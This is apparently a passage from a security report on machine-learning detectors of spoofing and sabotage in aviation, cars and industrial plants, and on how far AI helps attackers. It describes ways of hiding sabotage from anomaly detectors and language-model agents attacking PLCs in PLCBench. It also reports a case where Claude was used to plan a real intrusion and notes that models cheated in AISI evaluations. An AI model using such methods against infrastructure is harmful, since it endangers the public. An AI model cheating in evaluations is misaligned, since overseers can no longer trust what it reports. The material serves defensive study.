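dᵢ − dⱼ = c(tᵢ − tⱼ)

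Here d is the distance from the transmitter to each receiver, t is the arrival time, and c is the speed of light, about 300 metres per microsecond. Each pair of receivers narrows the transmitter's position to a curved surface, and four receivers are usually enough to find the point where the surfaces meet.

For example, an aircraft reports a position 40 km from receiver A and 70 km from receiver B. Its message should reach B 100 microseconds after it reaches A. If it reaches B 20 microseconds before A, the transmitter is 6 km closer to B than to A, and the reported position is false. With more receivers, controllers can also locate the transmitter and tell what kind of attack it is. A transmitter in a field suggests an invented aircraft, whereas one in flight a few kilometres from its reported position suggests spoofing. But the method needs several receivers within range and accurate clocks.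 A clock error of one microsecond changes the calculated difference in distance by 300 metres.

A single receiver can still check the signal. In open air, a signal becomes four times weaker when the distance to its transmitter doubles. If an aircraft's messages report that it has flown from 50 km away to 100 km away, but their signal strength stays constant, they may come from a fixed transmitter. A navigation receiver on board can similarly check that satellite signals arrive from different parts of the sky and agree with the aircraft's own clock. Buildings, antennas and the aircraft's turns also affect signals, so a learned classifier can combine several clues when none is conclusive.

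### Learning how aircraft fly

A model of normal flight can detect a false track without extra receivers. It predicts an aircraft's next position, speed, heading and altitude from the previous ones. Sudden jumps are easy to catch, but gradual changes are harder because each false message is close to the one before it.

In *New Machine Learning Approaches for Intrusion Detection in ADS-B*, Ngamboé, Marrocco and colleagues (2025) tested attack detection on real flights recorded by OpenSky, a network of volunteers' receivers. They first trained two neural networks to predict normal messages, then trained them further on flights with simulated attacks. In one attack, the reported altitude rose by an extra 82 feet with each message. At one update every 10 seconds, the error would pass 1,000 feet, the usual vertical spacing between airliners, in just over two minutes.

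A recurrent network called xLSTM had an F1 score of 0.989 and wrongly flagged 1.2% of normal samples, outperforming a transformer that scored 0.943 and wrongly flagged 5.6%. When xLSTM was tested on a type of attack absent from training, in which an aircraft appeared to stand still in the air, its F1 score fell to 0.910 and its false-alarm rate tripled to 3.6%.

These results are promising for gradual attacks, but the test was easier than detecting attacks in real air traffic. The altitude, speed and heading attacks grew by the same steps in training and testing, so the networks may have learned those particular rates of change. The test data was also split about evenly between the three attacks and normal flight, so about three-quarters of the samples were attacks, whereas attacks on real traffic are rare. If a control centre checked 200 flights once a minute, a false-alarm rate of 1.2%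 would produce about 144 false alarms an hour.

### Locating satellite-navigation interference

Real interference leaves traces in ADS-B data over whole regions, because many aircraft receive the same false signals. Park, Lee and Son (2026), in *Track-Consistency-Based GNSS RFI Monitoring Using Crowdsourced ADS-B Sensor Networks*, looked for such traces in 607 million reports from 8,015 aircraft over Northeast Asia. Their method learns local thresholds from the data and uses clustering, but no neural network. It has three stages:

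1. Select reports that imply a speed above 650 metres per second, which no airliner can reach.
2. Draw a smooth curve through the aircraft's neighbouring reports and measure how far the suspect position is from the curve. Also measure the jump from the previous report.
3. Group the confirmed anomalies by place and time, and keep only groups that involve at least two aircraft.

The second stage is necessary because the clocks in volunteers' receivers drift. A wrong time stamp can make an aircraft appear to move impossibly fast even though its reported position is on the normal path. The researchers set the threshold for each distance from ordinary reports nearby:

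τ = exp(μ + zσ)

Here μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the logarithms of the ordinary distances, and z sets how unusual a distance must be to count as an anomaly. The third stage separates interference from a fault on one aircraft. It also requires more anomalies in busy airspace, where they are more likely to occur together by chance.

The study compared periods before, during and after an official warning of unreliable GPS signals around Incheon in South Korea. In the four weeks before the warning, the first stage found 4,836 suspicious jumps, but the later stages identified no events among them. During the warning, which lasted about five weeks, the method found 54,309 jumps and identified 250 events involving 817 aircraft. In the four weeks afterwards, it identified 19 events. An earlier method without the path check found 56, 47 and 30 events in the same periods, so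 it would have given almost no sign that anything had changed.

The warning is only indirect evidence, because nobody recorded exactly when and where each burst of interference occurred. The method also misses slow drifts that never imply an impossible speed. Ngamboé and colleagues trained their networks to find these attacks, so a monitoring service would need both methods.

Park and colleagues also found a weakness in several public interference maps, which rely on the quality values that aircraft broadcast along with their position. In more than 99% of the anomalies confirmed during the warning, these values still met the minimum required of aircraft in the US. A spoofed receiver can give a wrong position with acceptable quality values, and a map based on those values will miss the error.

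Events found in this way show which airspace is affected but not where the transmitter is. Satellites in low orbit can help locate it. *GPU-accelerated Direct Geolocation of GNSS Interference* (2025) explains that they are usually far enough from the interference to keep receiving authentic navigation signals. They can use these signals to synchronise their recordings, then locate the jammer or spoofer from the differences between the recordings.

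### How common is the interference?

Interference with satellite navigation is now routine in some regions. *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), from the airlines' trade association IATA, reports about 1.5 million losses of GPS signal in some 30.7 million flights between August 2021 and December 2025. The rate rose from 28.1 losses per 1,000 flights in 2021 to a provisional 57.1 in 2025. One flight can lose the signal several times, so the share of flights affected in 2025 may be lower than 5.7%. The count may also miss spoofing, which can give the receiver a wrong position without cutting off its signal.

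*Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations*, a safety bulletin issued in July 2026 by the EU's aviation regulator, EASA, also reports that jamming and spoofing are still becoming more intense and sophisticated, especially near conflict zones. The share of affected flights is much higher near Russia than worldwide. According to GPS World's *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming*, Sweden and five neighbouring countries told ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, that interference had affected more than 27% of the region's flights in April 2025. Interference also occurs far from any front line. Noëth's *Dozens of aircraft affected by suspected GPS jamming over The Netherlands* (2026) reports that it affected dozens of aircraft in Dutch and nearby airspace on 9 November 2026.

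Automatic detection matters because pilots report few of these events. They reported between 2.6% and 8.1% of them in the months from December 2025 to May 2026, according to slides from an ICAO workshop (2026).

### Who can act on an alarm in a car?

A driver can do little with a warning about the CAN bus except slow down and stop somewhere safe. Regulators in many countries expect carmakers to monitor their fleets, but a carmaker's security staff may need hours or days to find the cause and prepare an update. Only the car can respond within seconds, and even then there is some delay. Koltai and colleagues used one-second windows for much of their testing, and a car at 100 km/h travels 28 metres in that time.

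An automatic response to an attack may disable something the driver needs. When the Jeep's brake unit received conflicting messages, it switched off the collision-prevention system. This stopped the simple injection attack that had worked on a Toyota Prius, but it also let an attacker disable a safety function just by causing a conflict. CAN has a similar rule that disconnects a unit from the bus if it registers too many errors, which keeps a faulty unit from blocking the others. The unit stays disconnected until something resets it. Researchers have triggered this rule to disconnect a healthy unit before impersonating it.

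Automatic responses are safer if they leave the brakes and steering alone. A car could switch off cruise control or cut the link between its internet connection and its driving network. In one of the ROAD attacks, the car accelerated to a fixed speed whatever the driver did with the accelerator. The brakes still worked, though the car sped up again whenever the driver released the brake. An automatic response that interfered with the brakes would have taken away the driver's best way to slow the car.

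### Who can act on an alarm in the air?

Aviation authorities can warn other flights and look for the transmitter, but they often learn of interference late. GAO's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* (2026) found that the US Federal Aviation Administration lacks tools to detect interference as it happens and investigates only after somebody reports it. In 2022, spoofing around Dallas airport delayed more than 230 departures. Europe is trying to detect interference faster. IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers, describes two tools from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. One, due in early 2026, finds past interference, and the other is meant to work in real time. Eurocontrol and EASA also plan to combine their monitoring into a single validated picture of interference across Europe, according to AIN's *EASA and Eurocontrol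 Publish GNSS Joint Action Plan* (2026).

Controllers can act within seconds if the detector is fast enough. Ngamboé and colleagues' more accurate network took 7.26 seconds to judge a message, in which time an airliner at 450 knots flies about 1.7 km. The transformer took 2.1 seconds but made more mistakes. The longer delay is not unusual, since air traffic radar updates every 5 to 12 seconds, but the researchers consider it too long for urgent decisions. Tower controllers may be able to look out of the window, but those handling distant traffic rely entirely on their instruments.

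Automatically removing a suspicious track from the screen would be dangerous because the aircraft may be real. It is safer to mark the track as doubtful and let the controller compare it with radar. If the aircraft has lost its way, the controller can guide it by radar. EASA also advises control centres to reassess how many flights they can handle and how far apart aircraft should be.

Pilots have no alert that distinguishes jamming from spoofing. They usually notice jamming at once because systems stop working, but spoofing can go unnoticed for longer. EASA advises crews to compare their position with ground-based radio beacons and to check satellite time against another clock. IATA recommends that they confirm their location with air traffic control before trying to fix the equipment. Receivers often take more than 30 minutes to recover after the interference ends, so a crew may still have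 a wrong position when it begins its approach.

False satellite positions have already led some airline crews to respond dangerously. An airliner's terrain warning system compares the aircraft's position with a stored map and warns the pilots to pull up if the ground is too close. A false position can trigger this warning at cruising altitude. EASA reports that some crews responded with steep climbs that they had not coordinated with controllers, which could bring them into the path of other aircraft. The terrain warning also takes priority over alerts about nearby traffic. A spoofing detector could mute the terrain warning automatically, but if it wrongly detected spoofing, the crew might get no warning of a real mountain.

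## Can attackers use machine learning to imitate normal behaviour?

Attackers can use machine learning to imitate normal behaviour, at least in tests. Anyone who can score how normal a set of readings looks can also search for harmful readings that score as normal. An autoencoder, for example, can hide an attack as well as detect one. An intruder can train it on recorded normal traffic, feed it readings from a sabotaged plant and send the operators its normal-looking output.

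### The attacker's problem

The attacker wants to do as much physical damage as possible without setting off the alarm:

maximise H(a), subject to S_t(a) ≤ h at every time t

Here, a stands for the changes the attacker makes to readings or commands, H is the physical harm, S_t is the detector's alarm statistic, and h is its threshold.

To solve this exactly, the attacker must know how the plant responds to each change, how the detector calculates its statistic, and what its threshold is. Few intruders know all of this, but they can use machine learning to estimate some of what they don't know from recordings of normal operation, which contain much of the same information.

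The attacker must also be able to alter at least one signal, and the effect depends on which device receives it. A false reading sent to a controller makes it act wrongly, while one sent only to the supervisory computer does no physical damage but can hide damage done in another way. Stuxnet hid its sabotage this way, without using machine learning.

### How much harm can go unnoticed?

The usual measures of a detector don't work against an attacker who always stays below its alarm threshold, because the detection rate is zero by definition. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, proposed measuring the harm such an attacker can still do. Their graph shows the largest deviation per unit of time that an attacker can cause undetected on one axis and the expected time between false alarms on the other. Raising the threshold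 makes false alarms rarer but lets the attacker cause more deviation. One detector is better than another if it allows less deviation for the same number of false alarms.

The tank with the frozen gauge shows how this works. Its detector expects the reported level to rise by 5 mm a minute, and uses a cumulative sum with an allowance d of 2 mm and a threshold h of 15 mm. This time the attacker doesn't freeze the gauge but reports a rise of 3 mm a minute. Every residual is 2 mm, exactly the allowance, so the sum never grows. The attacker can also use up the threshold at the start, with a single jump of 17 mm. After n minutes, the gap between the real and the reported level is:

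G_n = h + n·d = 15 + 2n millimetres

Suppose the controller stops the inflow at a reported 800 mm, and the tank overflows at 1,100 mm. If the attack starts at 500 mm, the reported level reaches 800 mm after 105 minutes, when the real level is 1,025 mm, so the inflow stops before the tank overflows. With an allowance of 3 mm, the tank would overflow after two hours, while the screen showed 725 mm.

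The smaller allowance only delays the damage. Reporting the true rate of fall produces no residual, so the attacker can keep the gap of 225 mm while the tank drains and then make it overflow during the next filling. The detector limits the speed of the attack, but whether the attack does harm depends on the size of the tank and how soon somebody checks the level.

Urbina and colleagues tried such attacks on a tank in the SWaT testbed, where a gap of 30 cm was enough to cause an overflow. A detector that judged each reading separately let the attacker spill a lot of water, unless its threshold was so low that it raised many false alarms. A detector that used a cumulative sum prevented spills at a setting that gave one false alarm every 170 minutes. The researchers consider that rate tolerable, but it means more than eight false alarms a day from a single tank, and they estimated it from eight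 hours of normal operation.

In another stage of the plant, the attacker made the water more acidic by forging its pH readings. Water below pH 5 damages filters and pipes. The attacker reached that level in less than three minutes against two of the detector's models and in more than five minutes against the most detailed one. No model could prevent this indefinitely.

In some processes a small bias cannot build up like this. ud din, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026), in *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems*, derive the condition for linear systems. If a constant bias contributes an amount c at each step, and a share λ of any deviation remains after one step, the total deviation after n steps is:

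c(λ + λ² + … + λⁿ)

In a tank, λ is 1 because extra water stays there, so the total, nc, keeps growing. If λ is 0.9, as it might be for the temperature of a vessel that loses heat, the total never exceeds 9c. An engineer can use this difference to decide which readings most need a second, independent measurement.

### Hiding an attack from a neural detector

*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) tested how well an attacker could hide physical sabotage from an autoencoder used to detect anomalies. The tests used 43 readings from BATADAL, a simulated water network, and 82 from the WADI testbed. The attacker could alter readings on their way to the supervisory computer, where the detector ran.

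They compared three attackers. The first replayed old readings. The second, the informed attacker, knew the detector and its threshold, and changed one reading after another until the score was low enough to avoid detection. The third, the learning attacker, knew only that the detector used deep learning, and trained a separate autoencoder on recorded normal traffic. The table shows the share of attack moments that the detector still flagged. When the attacks were not concealed, it flagged 60% on BATADAL and 68% on WADI.

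| Readings the attacker could alter | Replay | Informed attacker | Learning attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| BATADAL: all 43 | 0% | 14% | 14% |
| BATADAL: 20 | 93% | 22% | 38% |
| BATADAL: 4 | 68% | 35% | 49% |
| BATADAL: 2 | 73% | 52% | 55% |
| WADI: all 82 | 7% | 7% | 31% |
| WADI: 20 | 87% | 7% | 41% |
| WADI: 4 | 44% | 12% | 27% |
| WADI: 2 | 49% | 25% | 29% |

Replay worked best for an attacker who could alter every reading, and it needed no machine learning. When the attacker could alter only 20 readings, the old values contradicted the current ones, so the detector flagged more than it would have without concealment. The learned attack was useful when the attacker could alter some readings but not all. It became much weaker on BATADAL when the attacker could alter only a few, but on WADI altering two well-chosen readings was enough to hide most of the sabotage.

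These figures favour the attacker, who could choose the most useful readings. A real intruder may be limited to the readings from one PLC. With that limit, the learning attacker still reduced detection to 34% on BATADAL and 36% on WADI.

The attack also worked live. Erba and colleagues repeated five acts of sabotage on the WADI testbed, and the detector flagged four of them. When they altered all the reported readings, it flagged none. The learned attack took about 5 milliseconds per set of readings, well within the 10 seconds between sets.

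Some detectors are vulnerable to much cruder forgeries. Erba and Tippenhauer (2020), in *No Need to Know Physics*, replaced sensor readings with their long-term average, a flat line that a human operator would probably notice. This reduced the detection rate of one published detector from 63% to 6%, and those of two others from 47% and 28% to almost zero. The researchers had to rebuild the last two from their published descriptions, so the originals may behave differently. One of these rebuilt detectors checks rules learned from the data, most of which apply only when something changes, so it has little to check when every reading is constant.

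A fourth detector, which compared three sensors with one another and with their values 100 steps later, still caught every flat-line attack. It failed only when the attacker replayed earlier readings from all three sensors. When the researchers removed either comparison, a flat-line attack also evaded it.

*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) adds an attack that changes when network messages reach the detector but not the values in them. It also cites an earlier study of SWaT by Zizzo and colleagues, who hid real attacks from a neural forecaster by altering an average of 2.87 of 12 sensors.

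### A car that leaves its lane

Errors in a car's position in its lane accumulate over time. To exploit this, ud din and colleagues trained a neural network on recordings of normal driving, without giving it a model of the car or the detector. The attacker could forge only the car's sideways position but could read the other signals.

They first tested the network in a simulation of a 380 kg electric vehicle travelling at 20 km/h. The forged position led the steering system up to 2.51 metres off course, and the vehicle spent more than three seconds outside its lane. The standard residual-based alarm went off in 0.7% of the samples during the attack, compared with 0.9% in normal driving. The vehicle went only 0.83 metres off course when the network had no access to the other signals, and the alarm detected the attack when the network had no memory of earlier readings.

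The paper also claims that the attack evades five published intrusion detectors, which is only partly true. Two detectors that watched only the forged signal, including CANet, flagged 0.1% of the attack. The other three, which compared several signals, flagged between 23% and 28%, with thresholds that allowed 1% false alarms. A car could probably have detected this higher rate by counting flags over a second or so.

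In a second test, with real CAN hardware connected to a simulated truck, the attack changed the truck's speed by up to 7.7 km/h without raising the detector's alarm rate above normal. The researchers also trained the network on recordings from a real truck, but they did not attack a vehicle on the road. The method assumes that driving conditions during the attack match those in the recordings, which is harder to guarantee in traffic than in a simulator.

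### Decoding a car's messages

To forge a believable speed, an attacker must first find out which bits of a CAN message contain the speed. Defenders who check the content of messages also need to know this, and programs can help both sides by learning the encoding from recorded messages. The last bits of a speed value change in almost every message and the first bits rarely do, which helps a program find where the value begins and ends. The program can then compare the value with a known speed, such as one from a satellite-navigation receiver.

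This decoding is already common outside laboratories. Ud din and colleagues note that trucks use a published standard and that public databases of decoded signals exist for cars. Attackers therefore may not need to learn the encoding themselves.

Criminals have also injected CAN messages to steal cars. But a thief who wants to unlock and start a car has little reason to imitate normal driving, so these thefts are not evidence that anyone has used the stealthy attack in the field.

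### Invented aircraft and cloned voices

The same idea applies to aircraft tracks. *Using LSTM Encoder-Decoder Algorithm for Detecting Anomalous ADS-B Messages* (2017) trained a neural network on sequences of normal messages to flag false ones. An attacker with such a network could invent many tracks and broadcast the one with the most normal rating. *Detecting ADS-B Spoofing Attacks using Deep Neural Networks* (2019) notes that an attacker can also copy the timing of real transmissions.

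*Ontology-Based Anomaly Detection for Air Traffic Control Systems* (2022) notes that checks on the physical properties of messages assume an attacker cannot completely imitate a real aircraft. Multilateration could still expose a fake track broadcast from the ground, even if the track were perfectly realistic.

This research does not show that anyone has sent flight tracks generated by machine learning to a working control centre. Aircraft near conflict zones now broadcast false positions because their satellite navigation signals are being spoofed, which does not require a model of normal flight.

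Voice radio between pilots and controllers has no authentication either, so an attacker could give false instructions in a cloned voice. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) reports an experiment by Barrington and colleagues in which listeners identified AI-generated voices as artificial only about 60% of the time, and judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time.

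Software can help detect cloned speech, but poor sound quality makes detection harder. *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025) found that detectors missed far more cloned speech after someone had played it aloud and recorded it again. Aviation radio also distorts speech, so a detector used on it would need testing on radio recordings.

Criminals have used cloned voices in fraud, and the same paper cites a news report of a chief executive who lost $243,000 this way. But neither work included tests on air-traffic radio, and the fraud cases don't show that anyone has used a cloned voice there.

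Voice cloning may also help attackers less in aviation than in fraud. A pilot rarely knows the controller personally, so an impostor's own voice may be convincing enough. Procedure is the better protection, because pilots repeat instructions aloud and the real controller may hear the reply and correct it.

### Independent measurements

The most direct defence against imitation is a second measurement that the attacker cannot reach. In the tank, a separate float switch near the rim could stop the inflow even if the forged level looked normal. A detector can also compare the forged reading with related ones. Urbina and colleagues tested this on traffic from a large US water utility and found that an attacker who controlled one of two related signals had less room to forge it undetected when the detector modelled both signals than when it modelled that signal alone.

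A utility cannot duplicate every sensor, so it needs to know which ones matter most. Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors*, calculate how much evidence an attacker must reveal for each unit of harm:

Γ = min ‖Jb‖, over all changes b for which u·b = 1

Here b is a small change to the readings the attacker controls, u·b is the harm it does, and ‖Jb‖ is the size of its effect on the detector's residuals. If two changes each do one unit of harm, but one shifts the residuals by 1 and the other by 0.01, the attacker will choose the second. A Γ near zero therefore indicates a blind spot.

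They applied this to a hydraulic test rig with 17 sensors, counting a change as harmful if it made a program judge worn equipment to be healthier than it was. The detector did well on the usual test, flagging 82.8% of random changes to a single sensor. But for 64.7% of the combinations of compromised sensors and equipment they examined, at least one harmful change had almost no effect on the detector's residuals. They found no such combinations when the detector kept all 85 residuals instead of eight.

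The measure helps decide what to check first. Ten checks in order of Γ found a median of four working attacks, while ten in random order found none. A simpler ranking, based only on how strongly each set of sensors affects the result, also found four. Chebolu and colleagues then tried independent checks on farm statistics used to predict crop yields. One extra check reduced the number of source combinations with a harmful blind spot from six to two, and a second reduced it to zero.

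### Secret and changing checks

Keeping the detector secret gives only limited protection. The machine-learning attacker on the water networks never saw the detector, yet its forgeries worked against it and against two other types of neural network. On the hydraulic rig, attackers who had to practise on their own copies of the models did between about a third and all of the harm done by fully informed attackers.

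Checks that change are harder for attackers to prepare for. A controller can vary a pump's speed slightly at random and check whether the reported flow follows. A replay of old readings will fail because they don't contain the new variations. An attacker who can see the commands and calculate the right response in time may still pass. Erba and colleagues didn't test this defence because they assumed that the supervisory computer only received data. The variations can also add wear and disturb the process.

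### Physical laws

Detectors based on physical laws can catch some forgeries that fool detectors trained on past data. If water is flowing into a tank and none is flowing out, a constant level reading is wrong, even if the level was often constant in the past.

In simulations of a power grid, Urbina and colleagues compared two models for detecting attacks. One took account of the commands sent to the equipment, while the other only extrapolated from earlier readings. With the first model, the deviation an undetected attacker could cause was about ten times smaller. A controller that corrected for accumulated errors also brought the grid's frequency back to normal after an attack on the equipment, but not after an attack that used false sensor readings.

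Even a check based on a correct physical law must allow for some noise, and a patient attacker can exploit that tolerance. An attacker who controls every sensor and actuator can also make the readings fit the law perfectly while the plant does something else.

### What hardening costs

Making a detector stricter can make it less accurate. Reducing the tank detector's allowance from 2 mm to 1 mm would make the attacker's gap grow half as fast. But ordinary noise is also about 1 mm, so the cumulative sum would no longer fall back reliably, and operators would get more false alarms.

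Another way to harden a model is adversarial training, in which engineers add forged examples to the training data. This can also reduce accuracy, because a model that learns to disregard small changes may miss small signs of a real attack. Two recent tests did not find an overall loss:

- *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) retrained several detectors of network attacks. The average success rate of evasion fell from 56% to 25%, and balanced accuracy on a test set for robustness rose from 79% to 82%. The benefit varied between attacks.
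- *SDN-Based False Data Detection With Its Mitigation and Machine Learning Robustness* (2025) hardened a detector for false data in vehicles. Its accuracy against two versions of one evasion method rose from 1% to more than 93%, and its accuracy on ordinary attacks did not fall.

Both detectors had learned from labelled attacks. Erba and colleagues argue that adversarial training does not suit a detector that learns only from normal operation, because the defender has no attack examples to add.

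Retraining such a detector on recent data also exposes it to poisoning. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) contaminated the training data of 11 detectors on SWaT and found that those that performed well after clean training did not always do so after contaminated training. A plant that retrains its detector every month therefore needs to check that month's records for slow manipulation before retraining, using something other than the detector.

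## How much does AI help someone attack an industrial plant?

An intruder who wants to do physical damage to a plant usually has to get through five stages:

1. Enter the office network.
2. Find the link between the office network and the control network, and cross it.
3. Get a controller to answer, and read data from it.
4. Change a value that affects the physical process.
5. Keep the process in a harmful state despite the control logic, the safety equipment and the operators.

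An attacker can skip the first two stages if the plant has connected a controller directly to the internet. AI can help at every stage, and in laboratory tests language-model agents have completed the last three on their own. But in the best-documented real case, an attacker who relied heavily on AI did not get past the second stage.

### A forecast from 2020

Cary and Cebul (2020) expected machine learning to help only attackers who were already highly skilled. Their study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, explains that an attacker needs a hacker's skills to get into a plant's network and an engineer's knowledge to do damage there. To burst a pipeline, for example, the attacker has to know how much pressure the pipe can take, which pumps feed it, how to command them and which safety devices would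 intervene. Learning this takes time, and some attackers spent as long as seven months inside a network before they struck.

Even skilled attackers made mistakes. In 2017 a group broke into an oil and gas plant in Saudi Arabia and tampered with its safety system, but an error in their malware made the system shut the plant down. This exposed them before they could do lasting damage.

Cary and Cebul thought machine learning could shorten this preparation. An attacker could steal the records in a plant's historian, train a model of the process on them, and rehearse the attack on the model. Researchers had already trained such a model on data from a water-treatment testbed's historian, then used a second program to try random combinations of settings on it. They found 27 ways to make the simulated tank overflow, and further tests showed that attacks found on the model also worked on the testbed.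 But the testbed lacked the mechanical protection that might have prevented an overflow in a real plant.

The study concluded that such models would help skilled attackers but not less skilled ones, because an attacker would still have to steal the records, write code for unfamiliar controllers and put it in the right place. Language models have since weakened this argument, because they can read the manuals and write the code. The study's forecast about physical damage has held up better. Investigators have not reported that any of the attackers described below used a model of the plant to rehearse an attack.

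### From the office to the control network

In January 2026 an unknown attacker broke into the office network of Monterrey's water utility, as part of a larger campaign to steal data from Mexican government organisations. *AI in the Breach*, an analysis by the industrial security company Dragos, is based on more than 350 files from the campaign, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. The attacker used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and write the tools for it, and OpenAI's GPT models to process the stolen data.

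While mapping the office network, Claude found a server that exchanged data with the control systems. Nobody had given it any industrial background, but it identified the server's purpose and rated the server a valuable target. It then studied the manufacturer's documentation, drew up a list of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None of them worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control network.

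AI mainly saved the attacker time. Claude identified the industrial server within hours, and Dragos estimates that it also cut the work of writing tools from days or weeks to hours. The main script was 17,000 lines long but used techniques that anyone could look up. Dragos concludes that current models give attackers no new abilities against industrial equipment but make it easier for them to notice that equipment. This attacker had shown no interest in control systems before Claude identified one.

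Small Wars Journal (2026) goes further and argues that the attackers could not have found their way from the office to the control systems without AI. Dragos's evidence doesn't support this. Dragos says that mapping a network by hand takes considerably longer, not that it is impossible, and the route Claude found ended at a login page.

Stronger models can get further in an attack, at least if nobody tries to stop them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that take many steps to attack. Its May 2026 report *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's ranges. The model completed one, a simulated attack on a company network, in 6 of 10 attempts and the other, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability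 is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

A model that completes the whole attack in only 3 of 10 attempts can still be quite reliable at each step. If the seven steps were equally hard and independent, the model would need a success rate of about 84% on each one, since 0.84⁷ ≈ 0.3. Raising that to 95% would raise the success rate for the whole attack to about 70%. The real steps are unlikely to be equally hard, and ten attempts are too few for a precise estimate, but a small improvement at each step can make a long attack much more likely to succeed.

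The ranges were easier to attack than a real plant because the model started with access to the network and nobody was defending the network. AISI says its results do not show how well models would do against defended systems, and it plans to add active defences to future ranges.

Attackers may soon be able to do with downloadable models what now takes the most advanced ones. AISI also found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. An attacker who runs a model on their own computers doesn't have to worry that its developer will notice and close the account.

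### Planning an attack

In October 2026 Frenos, a company that sells security products, published tests of how well ten AI models could plan attacks on industrial systems. The models received information about possible targets and had to work out the steps to a given objective. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the tests included 2,520 attempts to produce a complete plan, and that three models succeeded about 90% of the time.

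The other results varied widely. Three models that Frenos considered among the most advanced succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9% of attempts. The best open-weight model from outside the US managed 36.2%, and the best American open-weight model 5.2%. Some models may have scored badly because they refused to help, but outsiders can't check this because Frenos did not name the models. Frenos used a fairly simple set-up, and its co-founder Harry Thomas said a better one could have improved the results.

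Frenos scored the plans but did not carry them out. A plan that looks complete may still fail because a controller does not respond or the process does not react as expected. The company also has a commercial interest in finding that industrial plants are in danger. The 90% figure is best read as evidence that some models can describe the usual steps of an industrial attack.

### Attacking real controllers

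In *PLCBench*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether language-model agents can carry out the last three stages on real equipment. They connected four commercial PLCs to a computer that simulated physical processes, such as a tank filling with water. Each PLC ran a real control program and received the simulated readings as if they came from sensors.

The agent started with network access to the PLC, the PLC's address, a description of the process and the harmful state it should bring about. It had no information about how to communicate with that particular PLC, what the PLC's control program did, or which of its stored values affected the process. It could monitor some of the readings and write and run its own code, and it was limited to 100 actions and one hour.

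The researchers first checked that the test was fair. They ran each process for an hour without an attack to confirm that it didn't reach the harmful state by itself, then used a script written with full inside knowledge to confirm that an attacker could reach that state. A program scored each run from recordings of the network traffic and the process rather than from the agent's claims. Independent scoring is important because models sometimes cheat in tests. AISI found cheating in all of its own cyber evaluations.

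Five models each attacked four processes on each of the four PLCs three times, for a total of 240 runs. The table shows how far they got.

| Stage | Runs that reached it | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Found the PLC's communication service | 191 | 80% |
| Read valid data | 142 | 59% |
| Sent a change that the PLC accepted | 141 | 59% |
| Changed a value that the process uses | 137 | 57% |
| Held the process in an abnormal state for 5 seconds | 115 | 48% |
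| Held the full harmful state for 30 seconds | 75 | 31% |

Most failures happened at two points. In 98 runs the agent never read any valid data, and in 62 it changed a value that mattered to the process but could not keep the process in the harmful state. Hardly any runs failed in between. Once an agent could read from a PLC, it could nearly always write to it, partly because the researchers had left the PLCs open to changes.

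The overall success rate is the product of three rates:

0.31 ≈ 0.59 × 0.96 × 0.55

Here 0.59 is the share of runs that read valid data, 0.96 is the share of those that then changed a relevant value, and 0.55 is the share of those that then held the harmful state. If every run had read valid data and the other two rates had stayed the same, the overall success rate would have been about 53%.

The researchers got a similar figure in a separate test, where they replaced the four PLCs with a software controller that always communicated in the same common way. All 60 runs changed a relevant value, and 30 held the harmful state.

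Whether agents could read data depended mostly on the PLC. They read valid data in 118 of 120 runs on two of the PLCs, but in only 24 of 120 on the other two. All 24 of those successes came from GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, while the other three models failed in all 72 of their attempts. Each manufacturer's method of communication appeared on only one PLC, so the study can't show whether the method or something else about the PLC made the difference. Zhou and colleagues warn plant operators not to rely on an unfamiliar PLC for protection, because a better model can work out how to communicate with it.

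Success rates also varied widely between models. GPT 5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs, or 79%, while the other four models together succeeded in 37 of 192, or 19%. GPT 5.5 was the only model that succeeded at least once with every combination of PLC and process, though it succeeded in all three runs with only nine of the 16 combinations. A real attacker would choose the best model they could get, so the 79% is more relevant than the average across models. OpenAI has since released stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra.

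The researchers counted a refusal as a failure, so the rates reflect how often the models refused as well as how skilled they were. An attacker who got around the refusals might do better. But the instructions told the agents to work methodically, changing one thing at a time and watching how the process responded, and an inexperienced attacker might not think to give that advice.

### Why an accepted command is not yet damage

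A PLC can accept a command that has no lasting effect. For example, a PLC might stop a pump when the water in a tank rises above four metres. If an intruder sends a command to start the pump when the tank is full, the PLC may accept it, but a fraction of a second later it checks the level again and stops the pump. The intruder's command may also change only a stored value that the control program never uses.

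Even when a command does affect the process, the control program acts to restore the normal state, and safety equipment may activate if that fails. Hackers can't access some of that equipment. Cary and Cebul give the example of a mechanical valve that releases excess pressure from a pipeline and has no connection to the network.

The four processes in PLCBench show how much this resistance matters. The last column covers only runs in which the agent had already changed a relevant value.

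| Harmful state | Built-in protection | Runs that held the state |
|---|---|---|
| Tank more than 85% full | Lowers the level from 90% | 25 of 34 |
| Temperature above 130°C | Forces cooling above 135°C | 20 of 36 |
| Tank more than 85% full and hotter than 60°C | Lowers a high level but leaves the heater as it is | 19 of 34 |
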